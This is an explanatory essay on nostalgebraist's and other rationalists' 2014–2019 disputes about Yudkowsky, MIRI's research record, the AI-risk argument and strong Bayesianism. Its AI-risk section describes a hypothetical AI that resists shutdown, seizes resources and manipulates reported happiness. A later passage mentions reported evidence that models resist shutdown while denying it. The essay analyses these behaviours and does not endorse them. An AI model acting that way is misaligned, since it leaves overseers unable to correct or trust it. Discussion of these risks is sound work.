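# nostalgebraist and the rationalists of Tumblr on Yudkowsky, MIRI and the case for AI risk, 2014–2019

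## Who was arguing, and about what?

From about 2014 to 2019, a pseudonymous blogger called nostalgebraist argued, mostly on Tumblr, with members of an online community known as the rationalists. The community had formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays and LessWrong, the discussion site he founded. Yudkowsky thought that people might one day build machines far more intelligent than themselves, and that such machines could destroy humanity without anyone intending it. In 2000 he had co-founded a nonprofit to hasten the creation of superhuman AI. It later turned its attention to this danger, and by 2014 it was called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The bloggers disagreed about how far to trust Yudkowsky, whether MIRI's research was any good, and whether the usual arguments for AI risk were sound. In 2017 nostalgebraist extended the dispute to probability theory with long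 critiques of the Bayesian view of reasoning that Yudkowsky taught and of a major mathematical paper from MIRI.

### The people

Yudkowsky was more the subject of these arguments than a participant in them. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the creation of LessWrong to between 2006 and 2009, along with the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning that gave the community much of its vocabulary. From 2010 his novel-length fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, brought in many more readers. After 2013 he mostly stopped posting on LessWrong, other regulars gradually left too, and the conversation moved to personal blogs and Tumblr.

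Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, wrote the blog Slate Star Codex and kept a looser Tumblr account under the name slatestarscratchpad. He defended MIRI in October 2014 and then wrote up the exchange in the Slate Star Codex post *Tumblr on MIRI*. At the top, he disclosed that he had done odd jobs for MIRI once or twice, several years earlier, and had no current affiliation.

MIRI's chief critic in that exchange was a different Tumblr user, su3su2u1, who claimed to have a doctorate in physics and a job in machine learning. There was some controversy over who su3su2u1 really was, so these credentials are best taken as self-description. They matter little to the main complaint against MIRI, which concerned publication and citation counts that anyone could look up. The same user also wrote an exasperated chapter-by-chapter commentary on Yudkowsky's novel, and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality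 full review* gave the novel 1.5 stars out of 5.

Judging by his public writing, nostalgebraist argued largely for pleasure. His main target was what he called strong Bayesianism, the view that Bayesian probability is the single correct way to do science and inductive inference (nostalgebraist, 2017). In a comment on *One-Magisterium Bayes*, a reply by tristanm (2017), he called the arguments for and against that view a "pet obsession" and said he had written about them for years because it was fun, without thinking it especially important. By 2022 he was posting regularly about language models on LessWrong, the community's own site, and asking there why people assume that advanced AI will pursue fixed goals. Those posts came after the Tumblr years, but they make it hard to see him as a hostile outsider.

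### How a Tumblr argument works

Tumblr users can reply to a post by republishing it on their own blog with their reply underneath. Anyone, including the original poster, can then republish that version with a further reply, forming a reblog chain. If two people reblog the same post with different replies, the chain splits, and neither branch shows the other. Each version appears on the blog of whoever added to it last. Readers mostly see the versions reblogged by people they follow, and no single page collects the whole conversation.

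The format encourages jokes and half-serious remarks, which readers then take more seriously than their writers intended. The October 2014 exchange began with a jibe from su3su2u1, who complained that the effective altruists they knew, people who try to direct money to where it does the most good, kept giving to an organisation that mainly produced fan fiction and blog posts. Alexander dismissed part of this as a mean-spirited potshot and answered the serious claim in it. A user called Tarn and a MIRI employee called Robby then joined in, and su3su2u1 later restated the remark more carefully. Alexander admitted that the conversation had by then become "kind of confusing".

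He tried to fix this on Slate Star Codex by sorting everything into lettered and numbered points, from A1 to E4, and presenting much of what he, Tarn and Robby had written as "our response". The result is surely easier to follow than the chain was, but in places readers can't tell which of the three defenders made which point.

Other sites had the same trouble on a smaller scale. In *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, a thread on MIRI's research forum, a software quirk prevented one researcher from replying directly to another person. The researcher had to label several comments as replies to "240" and was unsure of that person's name.

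### The case for AI risk

The argument most rationalists accepted at the time had reached a wide public through *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book for the academic journal *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. In outline, the argument has four steps.

1. AI may come to improve itself quickly. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, took this step from the mathematician I. J. Good: a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still, until the process had gone far past human intelligence. This is the intelligence explosion. For Yudkowsky the key issue was the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement each improvement buys. A toy calculation shows why that matters. Suppose every unit of gain lets the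 machine find a further *r* units. The total gain is then 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which levels off at 1/(1 − *r*) if *r* is below one (at two units, if *r* is a half) and grows without limit if *r* is one or more. How fast all this happens depends on a separate quantity, the time each round takes.

2. High intelligence does not bring human values. In this argument "intelligence" means skill at finding ways to reach a goal, whatever the goal may be. A machine could understand human morality well enough to predict every objection people would raise, and still give those objections no weight. Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis.

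3. Most goals give a reason to gain resources and resist shutdown. A machine built to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and can prove none if somebody switches it off. It needs no survival instinct and no lust for power to reach that conclusion, only the ability to plan. Bostrom's term is instrumental convergence.

4. So a badly specified goal could be fatal. Suppose the designers tell a machine to raise people's reported happiness, and it finds that controlling the reports is easier than making anyone happy. With ordinary software somebody notices the fault and corrects it. A machine that had outstripped its makers, and that had a reason to stop them from interfering, might not leave them the chance.

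The claims about goals are close to conceptual, and a philosopher can defend them without knowing much about how engineers build AI. The claim about rapid self-improvement is a forecast, and it accounts for much of the urgency, because if progress is slow, people have time to catch a bad goal and fix it.

Alexander gave a shorter version of the argument in 2014. He wrote that a few key insights might very quickly produce computers so much smarter than humans that their decisions would settle almost the entire future, and that most AIs had primitive goal systems that nobody had tested at that level. He asked his commenters not to debate whether any of this was likely, because the post was about MIRI as an organisation. A reader could accept all four steps and still think MIRI a poor place to send money, or admire its mathematics while doubting that an intelligence explosion was coming.

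Outside sceptics also debated the wider question. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk urging people to be sceptical of the standard assumptions, and doubly sceptical of the extreme-sounding claims and policies that seemed to follow from them. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answered him point by point.

### MIRI before and after 2013

Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and until 2013 it was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists an early project called Flare, a programming language meant to help create a superhuman AI. Between 2004 and 2009, under the executive director Tyler Emerson, the institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, gained the investor Peter Thiel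 as a donor and started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that ran from 2006 to 2012. It also created LessWrong, whose domain it still owned in 2024, according to LessWrong's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)*. The institute described its work on its 2008 website as fostering "research, education, and outreach".

By April 2013 the institute had sold the Summit to Singularity University and spun off its courses in rational thinking into a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. That month the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, wrote that it now did only research. After three months of planning, with advice from more than twenty outsiders, it would do less public outreach and shift its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI, the rationalists' term for AI that reliably acts in people's interests.

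Under Muehlhauser's plan for 2014, MIRI would go further and leave most outreach and most strategic research, such as work on when advanced AI might arrive, to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and similar groups. He also reported that AI researchers had begun to ask what the technical agenda was and what their students could do about it, and MIRI was still writing the answer. In the autumn of 2014 Alexander put MIRI's annual budget at about $1 million and counted seven research workshops to date. MIRI then announced, in *A forum for researchers to publicly discuss safety issues in advanced AI*, that it would open an online forum where its researchers and interested outsiders could trade drafts on technical problems in Friendly AI.

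The mathematical programme later became known as agent foundations. It studies how an ideal reasoner and decision-maker would work, on the theory that nobody can make a powerful AI safe without first understanding what it means for such a system to reason well. The work is closer to mathematical logic than to training AI systems.

People also disagreed about how sharply MIRI had changed direction in 2013. Alexander and Robby used the change to explain why MIRI had published so little mathematics by 2014. su3su2u1 called this a reframing, and recalled talks well before 2013 in which speakers from the institute described Friendly AI research as its primary purpose and themselves as uniquely placed to do it. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* gives some support to that memory, since it contains an old description of Yudkowsky as usually talking about MIRI, or a functional equivalent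 of it, creating Friendly AI. MIRI's plans from 2013 and 2014 do show a real shift in its work. But su3su2u1 probably had the stronger argument, because an organization whose founder expected it to build Friendly AI is unlikely to have thought of technical research as a sideline.

### The exchanges and what survives of them

In order of date, so far as the dates are known, the main exchanges were these.

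- October 2014: su3su2u1 and Alexander, with Tarn and Robby, dispute on Tumblr whether MIRI's output justifies its donations.
- September 2016 to 2017: MIRI announces, in *New paper* (2016), its work on logical induction, a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. During 2017 nostalgebraist publishes a critique, and researchers answer it on MIRI's forum.
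- June 2017: nostalgebraist publishes a long post against strong Bayesianism. On 29 June tristanm responds on LessWrong, and nostalgebraist joins the comments.
- Later: LessWrong users return to the Bayesianism post after Yudkowsky has published an essay on "toolbox thinking" that some of them regard as an answer to it. nostalgebraist disagrees, and argues the matter out with them at length.

After 2017 the trail is thin, and that last discussion is the only later exchange on which there is much to go on.

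The critique of Bayesianism is the best preserved. LessWrong has its opening definitions in nostalgebraist's own words and a list of its section headings. In the comments, nostalgebraist restated the central argument several times, conceded a technical point, and wrote some code to test what followed from it. The critique of logical induction has to be reconstructed from the researchers' replies in *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*. Those replies may misrepresent it, since people tend to answer the version of an objection that they find easiest. It helps that the researchers disagreed among themselves, with one taking the central worry more seriously than another had.

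The evidence for October 2014 is Alexander's summary. He took part in the argument but was fair, quoting su3su2u1 at length, with some insertions of his own in square brackets, and giving su3su2u1 the last word. He did not quote nostalgebraist, so his post doesn't show what nostalgebraist thought of MIRI that year. su3su2u1's Tumblr no longer exists. An archivist hosts copies of the posts but denies being su3su2u1 or endorsing them.

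In one of those copies, su3su2u1 credits nostalgebraist with the observation about Yudkowsky's novel that probabilities formed without magic in mind are worthless in a world with magic. The remark survives only secondhand. nostalgebraist used the Tumblr tag "big yud" for posts about Yudkowsky, but none of those posts are part of the evidence. He said his arguments against Bayesianism were scattered through several years of other Tumblr posts.

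## Were Yudkowsky, MIRI and their case for AI risk to be trusted?

Few of MIRI's donors in 2014 could check its mathematics, and nobody could test a forecast about machines that did not yet exist. Donors had to rely on who vouched for MIRI and what it had published, or assess the argument about AI themselves. The October 2014 exchange was nearly all about endorsements and publications.

### Endorsements

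Alexander began his defence on Slate Star Codex with the attention MIRI had won. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the physicist Max Tegmark had taken an interest, and Bostrom's bestseller drew at least partly on MIRI's ideas. In about a decade, the intelligence explosion had gone from a crackpot notion to a subject public intellectuals discussed. Alexander also said that the AI researcher Shane Legg had helped bring about an ethics board at Google. A MIRI grant had paid for some of Legg's early work.

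He admitted that he was giving MIRI credit for anything good that happened in the field, and that Google might have set up the same board if Legg had never heard of MIRI. But very few people had held this strange idea in 2000, one organisation had set out to spread it, and it had spread, so he assumed that the organisation was doing something right.

su3su2u1 thought this was all publicity and fundraising, and asked how many of the famous names had published anything in computer science or pure mathematics. Tegmark, for example, was mainly a cosmologist. su3su2u1 didn't think rich backers proved much either, because BlackLight Power had raised nearly $100 million over two decades, with several big names in energy behind it, even though its founder thought he could get energy by burning water.

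Alexander answered that publicity had been MIRI's job, and that nobody would dismiss it as self-promotion if Al Gore's nonprofit got millions of people to worry about the climate. He added that some of MIRI's admirers knew AI. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, had written a widely used textbook that had three pages on whether success in AI might end the human race, and cited Yudkowsky. Russell was also due at MIRI's next workshop. When su3su2u1 objected that none of these people worked for MIRI, Alexander conceded that Russell and Norvig might only have acknowledged MIRI's existence in a fairly friendly way.

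The BlackLight comparison shows that money and fame are poor guides, since hopeless projects attract them too. The textbook is better evidence because the people who wrote it knew the field. But they were vouching for the danger as a subject worth thinking about, not for MIRI's ability to do anything about it. Even Paul Christiano, lead author of the MIRI result that Alexander singled out for praise, asked readers not to take him as endorsing MIRI's views, in a statement that su3su2u1 quoted. Christiano thought a sudden, unanticipated leap to superhuman AI very unlikely, and he did not think MIRI much better prepared for the technical problems than future mainstream researchers would be.

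su3su2u1 also quoted Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had found MIRI's output per person low and its staff more interested in LessWrong posts and rationality training. A commenter called Gavin suspected GiveWell of bias, since endorsing a fringe charity would have cost it credibility with ordinary donors. Alexander didn't take the help. If GiveWell secretly liked MIRI, he replied, it could have kept quiet, and it had criticised MIRI openly. Other commenters set a lower bar. One announced that a link to Yudkowsky from the blog of the mathematician Timothy Gowers was reason enough to support MIRI, and said this was "only sort of a joke".

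### The research record

su3su2u1 counted 6 peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations on MIRI's website, covering the whole time since the institute began. su3su2u1 wrote that most people who finish a physics doctorate publish that much on their own in about half the time. Hardly anyone except MIRI itself and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute cited the papers. su3su2u1 also claimed to have written one physics paper with more citations than all of MIRI's peer-reviewed work combined, but nobody can check this because su3su2u1 wrote under a pseudonym.

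Alexander defended MIRI's staff. Of the fourteen people with "research" in their titles, three had doctorates in mathematics or computer science and two more were working on theirs. For some of the others, he cited prizes in student competitions, relying on a note from Yudkowsky, who had founded MIRI and so was not an independent source. Alexander thought this was a good record for a small institute that competed with Google for people and offered half the pay. su3su2u1 was unmoved, and said that people who worked with MIRI ought to be publishing with it. He added that talented students were easy to find, since four from a top computer science programme had recently helped him for a few days in return for pizza and beer.

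MIRI's defenders gave several explanations for its lack of papers. Much of its early work had asked how worried people should be about AI and when it might arrive, and no journal specialised in those questions. Its mathematics belonged to a field so new that it had almost no readers. Alexander compared this with his own research on a psychiatric questionnaire, where three or four teams mostly cited one another. Robby, who worked at MIRI, blamed a shortage of staff. MIRI wanted a science writer to turn results into papers, Christiano was busy, and Yudkowsky was so slow at formal writing that, Robby believed, a mathematics professor was tutoring him. Some rationalists in New York argued more combatively that academics waste their time chasing citations and that MIRI was lucky not to have to.

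Robby's explanation, that MIRI was trying to publish and falling behind, conflicts with the New Yorkers' view that it was right not to bother. Alexander had some sympathy with the New Yorkers, because his own study had required so many ethics forms. But a commenter called Sniffnoy pointed out that mathematicians avoid most of that paperwork, and that the hard part for them is writing the proof out properly.

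Several commenters thought this mattered more than journals. Jadagul, a research mathematician, said that a surprising number of proofs fail between the sketch and the finished document. MIRI had less excuse than most for stopping at the sketch, since it argued that nobody could be trusted to build safe AI from a design that only seemed right. "They should have a higher burden for clean writeups than anyone else," Jadagul wrote. Another commenter, Douglas Knight, had never seen a good researcher's result fail during the writing, though he had seen plenty fail years after publication. He thought that outsiders found most errors while trying to understand a result, which would make outside readers even more necessary for MIRI.

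su3su2u1 used the last word to say that the defenders had misunderstood the point about citations. They had heard a complaint about prestige: publish more, and important people will notice you. su3su2u1 meant something simpler. The purpose of MIRI's outreach was to get AI researchers working on its ideas, and citations show how many of them are doing so. Endorsements are at best a step on the way. "Why should I measure the means when I can directly measure the ends?"

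This is the best argument in the exchange because su3su2u1 accepts Alexander's claim that outreach was MIRI's mission and judges MIRI on how well it did that. The argument is limited because citations take time to accumulate, especially in a new field. su3su2u1 granted that MIRI's new director seemed to be fixing its problems and that a disproportionate share of its successes were recent. But giving money to an institute with a poor record because it might be changing still looked like a bad bet.

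Later evidence weakens the defenders' main excuse, that MIRI had only just turned to mathematics. In an appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) described its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research. Fundraising pages simplify history, but this description is much closer to what su3su2u1 remembered than to Alexander's description of MIRI as an "outreach and awareness-raising organization".

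By the end, the two sides agreed that MIRI had done well at bringing AI risk to public notice and badly at publishing in journals. Alexander wasn't sure what a donor should conclude even if su3su2u1 was right. He thought hopeless incompetents deserved less money, but inexperienced amateurs might deserve more, along with some prodding, if they were the only people attempting something necessary. The exchange did little to change his own opinion of MIRI. Robby mentioned that worried donors could give to the Future of Humanity Institute, which had published plenty of papers.

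None of this shows whether the warning was true, because the quality of a research institute doesn't settle whether it is right about a danger. Two commenters on Slate Star Codex tried to find a rule that outsiders could use. Richard suggested checking whether people worry more as they learn about a subject, as with climate change, or less, as with nuclear power. The few people who knew a lot about AI risk were very worried. Froolow replied that believers in a secret race of lizard-men also know a great deal about lizard-men and worry about them constantly. To separate real expertise from imitation, Froolow proposed looking at citations, because they require an established expert to put some reputation at stake.

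Froolow found a flaw in Richard's rule. People mostly take up a subject like superintelligence because it already worries them, so their worry is weak evidence. But other AI researchers' silence was weak evidence too, because many had never considered the question. *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) reports that many machine learning researchers did not know anyone was trying to reduce the risk from superintelligence.

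### Yudkowsky's own authority

One researcher in that 2017 post did know of Yudkowsky, and had a very low opinion of him and of everything associated with him, including effective altruism. The researcher cited an early Yudkowsky text, *So you want to be a seed AI programmer*, as "clearly written by a crank". The post's author had at first taken the same text for a parody of Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's name made the warning about AI risk harder for readers like these to believe.

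nostalgebraist's posts about Yudkowsky are missing, but in 2015 Alexander defended Yudkowsky against a different critic, Topher Hallquist, who had accused the rationalists of "crackpot tendencies" and of being against scientific rationality. In Slate Star Codex's *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*, Alexander objected that the article was mostly a list of Yudkowsky beliefs that Hallquist thought false or overconfident. He accepted that this was partly fair, given Yudkowsky's influence. But Margaret Sanger was a eugenicist, and that is a poor criticism of Planned Parenthood today.

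This works well as a defence of the community, but it does less for anyone who believed in the danger of AI because Yudkowsky did. Sanger's opinions have no bearing on how well a clinic treats its patients, whereas Yudkowsky's errors in other forecasts have some bearing on a forecast that people accept on his word, though it is hard to say how much. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a later post on the EA Forum, made an overall claim about how far to defer to him, which its author later decided needed either a fuller defence or deletion.

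### The argument itself

People who can assess the argument for themselves don't need to defer to anyone. In another post on Slate Star Codex, Alexander reduced it to the claims he thought it needed: AI will eventually far surpass people, our existence will then depend on its goals, and useful research is possible now and unwise to put off.

This version of the argument would hold even without an intelligence explosion, if machines improved slowly over a century, so Christiano's doubts about a sudden leap don't weaken the case that AI is dangerous. They matter more for the claim about research, because the further off dangerous machines are, the less likely mathematics from 2014 is to apply to them, and the more time people will have to start the research later.

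Timing also divided Alexander's commenters. One of them, Bugmaster, asked why anyone should give to MIRI rather than buy malaria nets or watch for asteroids. Alexander replied that a nuclear war or an asteroid strike might never happen, whereas superhuman AI would certainly come if the theory was right and science kept advancing. He added that a friendly AI could also cure malaria as an afterthought, and that all the groups working on AI risk together had a few million dollars, while nuclear disarmament had billions. Bugmaster wanted to know how likely the catastrophe was by a given date. Alex Richard answered that Leonardo da Vinci, having seen birds, could be almost certain that flying machines were possible without knowing whether they were 40 years away or 4,000. But Bugmaster didn't need the exact decade, only some idea of which disaster was likely to come first. That seems a fair demand,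 because a donor can't compare dangers without rough dates. Alexander's point about how little money the field had is the stronger reason to give, since a small field can make good use of money even when the dates are vague.

The evidence includes no objection to the AI-risk argument by nostalgebraist from these years, so the ones that follow are other people's.

In his talk *Superintelligence*, on the site Idle Words, Cegłowski questioned how fast a machine could improve itself. He pointed out that he had to be born, grow up and go to school before he could give the talk. Computers work tens of thousands of times faster than people, but he argued that believers in an intelligence explosion must also suppose that a machine could redesign itself and move into the new design without relearning everything at a human pace. This objection doesn't address how much each round of improvement would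 gain. The natural reply is that software, unlike a child, can copy what it has learned, although a redesigned system might not be able to use the old one's knowledge.

Other critics objected to how Bostrom used the word "intelligence". The computer scientist Ernest Davis complained that Bostrom treated it as a single quantity with no upper limit, and imagined a machine that could outwit eight billion people and become virtually omnipotent. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replied that Bostrom never called intelligence infinite or said that it would bring omnipotence. This answers Davis well but leaves a subtler problem. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom moves between three meanings of the word, including the ability to do most or all of the mental work that people can do and a quantity measurable on a single scale.

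Such a shift could matter a good deal, because runaway growth only requires a machine to be good at designing AI, the skill that feeds back on itself. To overpower humanity, the machine would also need to be good at strategy, persuasion and practical engineering. Those abilities arrive together if intelligence is one quantity. Otherwise, somebody has to argue that skill at designing AI brings the rest along or can quickly build them, which is plausible but a separate claim.

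After GPT-4 appeared in 2023, some people argued that MIRI should worry less, because the model seemed to understand human values rather well. But the orthogonality thesis had always allowed that an AI could understand human values without adopting them as its goals. GPT-4 is evidence against the view that getting an AI to understand them would be the hard part, and people still argue over whether MIRI held that view.

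### What MIRI and nostalgebraist say now

MIRI's case has become more urgent. In *The Problem*, which Yudkowsky and five co-authors posted in August 2025, MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Its researchers expected "an unprecedented catastrophe" if such AI arrived this decade. Many senior AI researchers have signed a one-sentence statement, cited in *The Problem*, calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2014 su3su2u1 said AI researchers were not paying attention to the danger, but now they are. It is as hard to tell how much MIRI contributed to this change as it was with Google's ethics board. Around 2022 MIRI also turned from technical research to warning the public, so Alexander's comparison with Al Gore fits it much better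 now than when he made it.

By then nostalgebraist had a different worry. A language model first learns to continue any kind of text, and its developers then train it to write the part of a helpful AI assistant. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argued that the developers had barely specified who this assistant was. The model has to fill the gap, partly from what people have written about AI, including a great deal about AI turning against its makers.

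MIRI argued that the danger comes from an AI capably pursuing almost any goal. Nostalgebraist described a problem that begins with careless writing, and he thought it might be quite easy to fix. Answering a reader of *the void*, he urged developers to imagine someone they would want around, write that character in full, and be honest with it about being an AI that people had made. He thought its refusals and helpfulness should follow from its personality. He found the discussion of AI risk lopsided, with endless inventive detail about how AI might betray us and hardly any about what a good AI would be like, but he didn't want people to stop discussing the risk.

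A commenter called evhub agreed with nearly all of the essay, except its claim that talk of future misalignment has much effect on the models. Another reader asked what the alternative was, since never mentioning the risks would probably be worse. The same reader pointed to evidence that models sometimes resist being shut down, although the assistant, when asked, says it wouldn't. On MIRI's account, a capable planner might well resist whatever character it was playing. The model could also be acting out the AI it has read about. The difference matters a lot in practice, because better writing about AI might fix the second problem but would do little for the first.

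nostalgebraist has kept watching these characters. In April 2026 he posted what he called "subjective observations" that assistant personas seemed increasingly incoherent. That is hard to reconcile with a machine single-mindedly pursuing one fixed goal, though a muddled surface could hide steadier aims beneath it. The reader who raised the shutdown evidence had suggested an experiment that might help: train a model to behave consistently with everything Abraham Lincoln wrote. Lincoln was a real person, so his character ought to hang together. If the invented assistants then showed faults that the Lincoln model lacked, poor writing would be the likely cause.

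## Is Bayesian probability the standard for all good reasoning?

Besides warning about AI, Yudkowsky taught the rationalists a theory of good reasoning centred on Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. This was the part of his teaching that nostalgebraist attacked at greatest length.

### Bayes' rule and Yudkowsky's claim for it

Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* explains the formula with an invented disease that about 20% of patients have. A test strip turns black for 90% of the patients who are ill, but also for 30% of those who are healthy. Of 100 patients, 20 are ill, and 18 of them get a black strip. So do 24 of the 80 healthy ones. That makes 42 black strips, 18 of which belong to ill people, so a patient with a black strip has an 18 in 42 chance of being ill, or about 43%. In symbols,

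P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where H is the hypothesis (the patient is ill), E is the evidence (the strip is black), and the bar means "given". Statisticians call the 20% the prior and the 43% the posterior.

Nobody in the dispute doubted Bayes' theorem, but Yudkowsky claimed much more for it. In *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* he set out to build theses about human rationality and the philosophy of science "on a Bayesian foundation". In one of the Sequences he argued that a mind that starts ignorant and ends up with accurate beliefs must have done something like Bayesian updating, whether or not it knew. Otherwise, he wrote, the match between its beliefs and the world would be a fluke, like an egg unscrambling itself.

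Yudkowsky held that whatever finds the truth has a Bayesian structure. He accepted that the reverse isn't true, since a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule perfectly from a bad enough prior can still end up badly wrong. A reader called Silas objected to the claim on the grounds that evolution could have built accurate beliefs straight into the brain. Another reader answered that natural selection is itself a kind of Bayesian updating, with gene frequencies as the priors and fitness as the evidence. That answer meets the objection, but it stretches the word "Bayesian" to cover almost any process that sorts better from worse.

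In June 2017 nostalgebraist answered with "Bayes: a kinda-sorta masterpost", which separated two positions. Weak Bayesianism holds that Bayesian methods are very often the right tool in statistics and machine learning. He thought this might well be true, but he wanted an explanation that judged a tool's power by something other than how Bayesian it was. Strong Bayesianism, which he mainly opposed, adds that other methods work only to the extent that they are Bayesian underneath, much as willow bark works because of the aspirin in it. He attributed this view to Yudkowsky and the physicist E. T. Jaynes, and called it "dead wrong".

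### Hypotheses nobody can list

A Bayesian reasoner needs a full set of possibilities, called a hypothesis space, with probabilities that add up to 100%. The medical example has two possibilities, ill and healthy, but everyday questions have far more. Twenty yes-or-no statements can combine in just over a million ways, and 300 can combine in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe.

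Nostalgebraist objected not only to the size of the list but also to the theory's assumption that a reasoner who knows about some hypotheses knows every logical relation between them. This is called logical omniscience, and people don't have it. Anyone can see, if asked, that "California is a US state in 2100" implies "the US exists in 2100", an example he credited to Jadagul. But people don't have a table of all such implications in their heads, and they have never thought of most of the statements it would contain.

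He suggested on LessWrong that people instead have a sort of credence generator, which gives them a rough feeling of how plausible a statement is when they hear it. Suppose event A feels "very likely", event B feels "pretty likely", and A and B together also feel "pretty likely". These are fine as rough feelings. But if each feeling has to become a number, and "pretty likely" becomes 80%, then B has a probability of 80%, and so does B together with A. That leaves 0% for B happening without A, even though the person thinks this could easily happen.

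They can fix this "leak", as nostalgebraist called it, by changing a number. But they know so many logical facts that he expected new leaks to keep appearing, so he doubted that the numbers described anyone's real beliefs, even approximately. He still found probabilities useful for single decisions. A person can work out that a plan is worth trying only if its chance of success is above 97%, and then ask whether it feels that likely. This translates a feeling into a number once, and doesn't rely on the translation working everywhere else.

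### New ideas, priors and regularization

He also complained, in a section of the masterpost on new ideas, that Bayes offers no method for generating hypotheses. A commenter called TheAncientGeek made the same complaint in tristanm's thread. Suppose a scientist considers only straight lines, and the data lie on a curve. Updating will find the best straight line but never a curve. If somebody else then proposes a curve, the straight lines already have all the probability, so the curve has to take its share from them. Bayes' rule gives no way to work out how large that share should be, because the proposal is a new possibility, not a new observation.

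The usual defence is that an ideal reasoner would have given every possible hypothesis some probability from the beginning, so no idea could be new to it. That is consistent, but it describes a reasoner with unlimited memory and gives a human scientist little help. Nostalgebraist also took up the comparison between Bayesian updating and natural selection. Selection changes how common existing variants are, much as updating changes the probabilities of existing hypotheses, but mutation supplies new variants, and Bayesian updating has no counterpart to that.

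The answer also depends on the prior, which can be hard to choose. If 2% of patients had the invented disease instead of 20%, a black strip would mean about a 6% chance of illness, not 43%. A doctor can take the prior from earlier patients, but someone judging a new theory of physics has no such record. Jaynes recommended the most noncommittal distribution that fits what one knows. A LessWrong commenter who otherwise defended Bayes thought this was a useful tool but an overreach as a general principle. The commenter suggested trying a range of plausible priors to see whether the evidence brings the answers close together. Often it does, and then the choice of prior hardly matters. When it doesn't, Bayes' rule gives no way to tell whose prior was better.

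The masterpost discussed the successes of Bayesian statistics under the heading "It's just regularization, dude". Regularization means limiting how closely a model fits its data, to keep it from fitting noise. Suppose a coin lands heads on all three tosses. Based on those tosses alone, the estimated chance of heads is 100%. A cautious statistician might add one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, and estimate the chance at 4 in 5. A Bayesian who started by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely would get the same answer. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Economists argue about Bayes* (2013), also mentioned modern Bayesian techniques alongside "corresponding non-Bayesian approaches to regularization".

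If the prior helps because it restrains the estimate, it doesn't have to be anybody's real belief. One LessWrong commenter drew the opposite conclusion from a similar argument by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, arguing that anyone who regularizes is doing Bayesian inference and is just as open to the charge of subjectivity. Since each description can often be translated mathematically into the other, the mathematics can't settle which is more fundamental. Common practice slightly favours nostalgebraist's view, because people commonly choose how much to regularize by checking which setting predicts best on held-out data, rather than by consulting their prior beliefs.

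A more recent post, *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, extends this to the history of statistics. It argues that people generally found good techniques by looking for something that worked, and proved only afterwards whether the techniques were Bayesian. It adds that any non-Bayesian parts typically did no harm and sometimes helped. A commenter replied that judging which techniques work already takes initial intuitions and past experience, which looks Bayesian. But this has the same weakness as the reply to Silas. If all learning from experience counts as Bayesian, the claim is hard to refute but no longer helps anyone choose a method.

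### California in 2100

Kaj_Sotala shared the masterpost on LessWrong in September 2018, according to the site's index page for *Bayes' Theorem*. In the comments, one defender of Bayes argued that leaks were not a big problem, because a person's actual beliefs are the odds they would bet at now, however messy, and fixing a leak is just another Bayesian update.

At first nostalgebraist replied that this would require a probability for "A implies B", which he had never seen in any treatment of Bayes. The defender pointed out that, in the logician's sense, "A implies B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so its probability is P(A and B) + P(not A), which is well defined. nostalgebraist conceded this, and admitted that he had conceded it in an earlier argument and then forgotten.

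The defender then worked through the California example. A is "California will be a US state in 2100" and B is "the US will exist in 2100". Someone who hasn't thought about the connection gives each 98% and treats them as independent. Then they notice that A implies B, rule out "A and not B", and scale up the remaining possibilities so they add up to 100% again.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
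| A and B | 96.04% | 97.96% |
| B and not A | 1.96% | 2.00% |
| A and not B | 1.96% | 0% |
| Neither | 0.04% | 0.04% |

A is now 97.96% and B is 99.96%. This makes the US more likely to survive than California is to remain part of it, as it should be. The defender admitted that the numbers still looked a bit fake, but attributed this to starting from ignorance and expected more data to correct them.

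nostalgebraist didn't think the starting point described anybody. To put 1.96% on "California is a US state and the US doesn't exist", a person has to consider whether that could happen, and as soon as they do, they see that it couldn't. Before that moment they have no number for it at all.

He then wrote code to try the method on longer chains, where each statement implies the next. For example, if three statements start out independent, each with a probability of 70%, the two implications leave four of the eight combinations of true and false.

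| First | Second | Third | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 |
| false | false | true | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 |
| false | true | true | 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147 |
| true | true | true | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343 |

These add up to 0.580. The third statement is true in all but the top row, so its new probability is 0.553 / 0.580, or about 95%. With five statements the last one reaches 99%, and with ten it reaches 99.988%. The only new information is how the statements are related. If every statement starts at 50%, the ends of the chain still move towards certainty, but more slowly. The last of ten reaches 91% and the first falls to 9%.

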